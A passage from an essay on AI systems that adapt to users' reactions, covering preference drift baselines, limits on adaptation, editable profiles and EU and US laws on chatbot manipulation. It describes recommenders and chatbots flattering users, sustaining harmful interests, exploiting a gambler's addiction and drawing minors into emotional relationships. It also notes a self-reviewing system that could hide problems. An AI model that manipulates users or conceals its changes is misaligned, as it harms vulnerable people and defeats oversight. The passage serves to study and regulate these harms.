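Both methods compare the person with a version of them that the system hasn't influenced, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three substitutes. A developer can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how preferences normally develop, or assume preferences stay as they were at the start. In their test, all three reduced the drift by similar amounts, though simulating a trusted policy reduced it slightly more.

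The choice of comparison matters more outside a simulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see and take in all the available content, but nobody can collect data from such people. Their random feed removes the recommender's control but still influences people. In their simulation, it led users to preferences that differed both from those the recommenders produced and from those the users started with.

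It is hard to say what would correspond to a random feed for a chatbot, since a random answer to a medical question would be useless. The developer could compare users with people who have no chatbot, who use a search engine, or who ask a friend. But the gambler would probably see betting advertisements somewhere else if he had no assistant, so a system could leave him gambling just as much and show no influence against that baseline. A developer who picks a baseline is therefore deciding which influences on a person are normal. This is one case of a broader problem, since Carroll and colleagues found that each of their eight objectives either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical.

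### Limiting what adapts

A developer can avoid some of these calculations by restricting which parts of a system respond to reactions. It could let an assistant adjust its length, vocabulary and pace freely, but require an explicit instruction before the assistant changes how it handles facts, safety or serious life choices. The assistant may write shorter paragraphs for a reader who skips long ones, but it shouldn't conclude that she no longer needs flood warnings because she skips them. She can tell it to leave out a topic, but it shouldn't report something false even if she tells it to. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, context could similarly override guidelines on style but not the more important defaults.

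In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose a technical version of such a limit. The developer trains a range of policies in advance, each with a different balance between goals, such as cleaning a room and not disturbing the people in it. The robot watches its user's face or listens for a sigh, and switches policies in response. It can adjust in small steps, but it never learns new behaviour from the user's reactions. This should make testing easier, because a developer could check every policy before release and remove any that flatter or deceive.

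The proposal is still untested. Harland and colleagues warn that a system that reviews its own behaviour could hide problems, and they recommend that it explain its changes to users. They also note that it can adapt only after it has made a mistake. Users' reactions could also still push it towards the worst end of the permitted range. If a user frowns at every piece of bad news, the robot may settle on the least frank policy available.

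The main objection to letting an AI adapt its style freely is that style also persuades. When Kirk and colleagues made an AI warmer and more confiding, people were keener on AI companionship after a month. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, which concerns a Washington State bill, Pincus argued that these chatbots' most powerful technique for holding people's attention is calling themselves "I". If he is right, a chatbot can manipulate people even through its choice of pronoun.

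The evidence doesn't support treating all style as equally dangerous. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot's effect depended on whether it took people's side, not on how warm it sounded. Kirk and colleagues changed much more than tone. It seems reasonable to let an assistant adapt the length of its sentences but not how much affection it shows.

The length of an answer can also affect decisions, for example if a shorter answer about a medicine leaves out the side effects. A developer could give people the same information in two styles and see whether they decide differently. If they do, the AI should change that feature of style only when instructed to.

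Such limits are worst for people who rarely give instructions, such as a gambler too ashamed to ask for help. The assistant could tell all its users from time to time what kinds of help they can switch on. The gambler could then decide whether to use any, without the assistant revealing that it had noticed anything.

### Profiles that users can read, correct and erase

Users can catch some mistakes if they can see what a system has inferred about them. Gao and colleagues' CIPHER stores the preferences it infers as descriptions that users can read and correct, and PAHF's notes are also in plain language. The reader of alarming news might find "prefers stories about disasters" in her profile and delete it. She couldn't do this with UPSHIFT, which stores her preferences as a long list of numbers.

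Users who can read their profile may still be unable to erase it. PAHF's agent can add, find, list and rewrite notes, but Liang, Kruk and colleagues don't describe a command for deleting them, and their experiments didn't involve users who inspected or edited the notes about them. Erasing is also harder if a company has used someone's reactions to train the model itself, because deleting the notes doesn't undo the training. It is much easier if the company keeps everything personal outside the shared model, as CIPHER does.

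Most people probably won't look at their profiles often, given how few bother to rate an answer. Those who do may not spot the problem. Bob would read "enjoys conspiracy videos", agree with it and leave it unchanged. The gambler might learn from his profile that he is most tempted at eleven at night, and so might anyone who picked up his phone. A profile that contains guesses about unspoken wants therefore needs at least as much protection as a diary.

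An erasable profile has one use beyond correcting mistakes. The reader could switch to a blank profile for a few weeks and see whether she still looks for disaster stories. If her interest faded, that would suggest the feed had been sustaining it. Like the farm labourer's move back to the country, the test wouldn't be conclusive, but she could run it without knowing how the recommender works.

### What the law forbids

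The European Union's AI Act now makes some of these safeguards mandatory. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act prohibits, including harmful manipulation and deception, harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. These three bans have applied since February 2025. Amendments in 2026 delayed some of the Act's other requirements, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as leaving the main provisions in place.

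The EU ban on emotion recognition would probably stop an employer from using the frustration on workers' faces to tune an AI office assistant. It doesn't cover a companion app at home, but the European Commission classes emotion recognition outside the ban as high-risk, which brings stricter duties. An assistant that learns from edits or reading time may not need to recognise emotions.

The ban on manipulation is broader but harder to apply. Digital Compliance Bureau's *Prohibited AI Practices* summarises it as covering harmful techniques that materially distort behaviour. A chatbot that tricks someone into a ruinous purchase would be a fairly clear case, but a feed that makes someone slightly more anxious every month would not, because a court would have to decide what the person would have been like without it. Developers face the same baseline problem. A further EU law may deal with specific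 designs instead. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a draft Digital Fairness Act would ban practices such as fake notifications.

American states have concentrated on children and companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with such laws by September 2026. Ten had extra protections for minors, which generally include measures against maximising engagement through tactics such as offering points for staying.

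The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* is among the more specific laws. It requires reasonable measures against techniques that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* lists examples, including excessive praise and prompting a child to come back for companionship. The law and a similar one in Oregon take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that individuals can sue under both. But Washington's law exempts general virtual assistants, according to the law firm Hunton, and companies have no duty to find out how old their users are, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

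California's 2025 act requires companies to remind minors to take a break every three hours, but it lacks the stronger limits on manipulative engagement in Washington's and Oregon's laws (Morgan Lewis, 2026). A stricter bill failed that year. The governor said he wanted to protect children without effectively banning them from using the technology (quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* analysis). In September 2026, he signed a law that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

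New York went furthest in regulating how chatbots behave. A law signed in October forbids companion chatbots to flatter users under 18 or claim to have emotions, starting on 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). According to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the law can also apply to general-purpose assistants, treats users as children until they show they are adults, and restricts the use of things a child has confided earlier. This last restriction would directly limit personalisation, since a chatbot's memory of a child's secrets is part of what makes it persuasive. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's terms are vague, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

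These state rules mostly restrict what a chatbot may do with a child, and leave companies free to train on adults' heart and thumb reactions and session lengths. The gambler is an adult, so these limits on engagement wouldn't help him if an app timed its betting offers to his pulse. Under the EU's bans, he would still have to show that the app had manipulated him or exploited his addiction in a harmful way.
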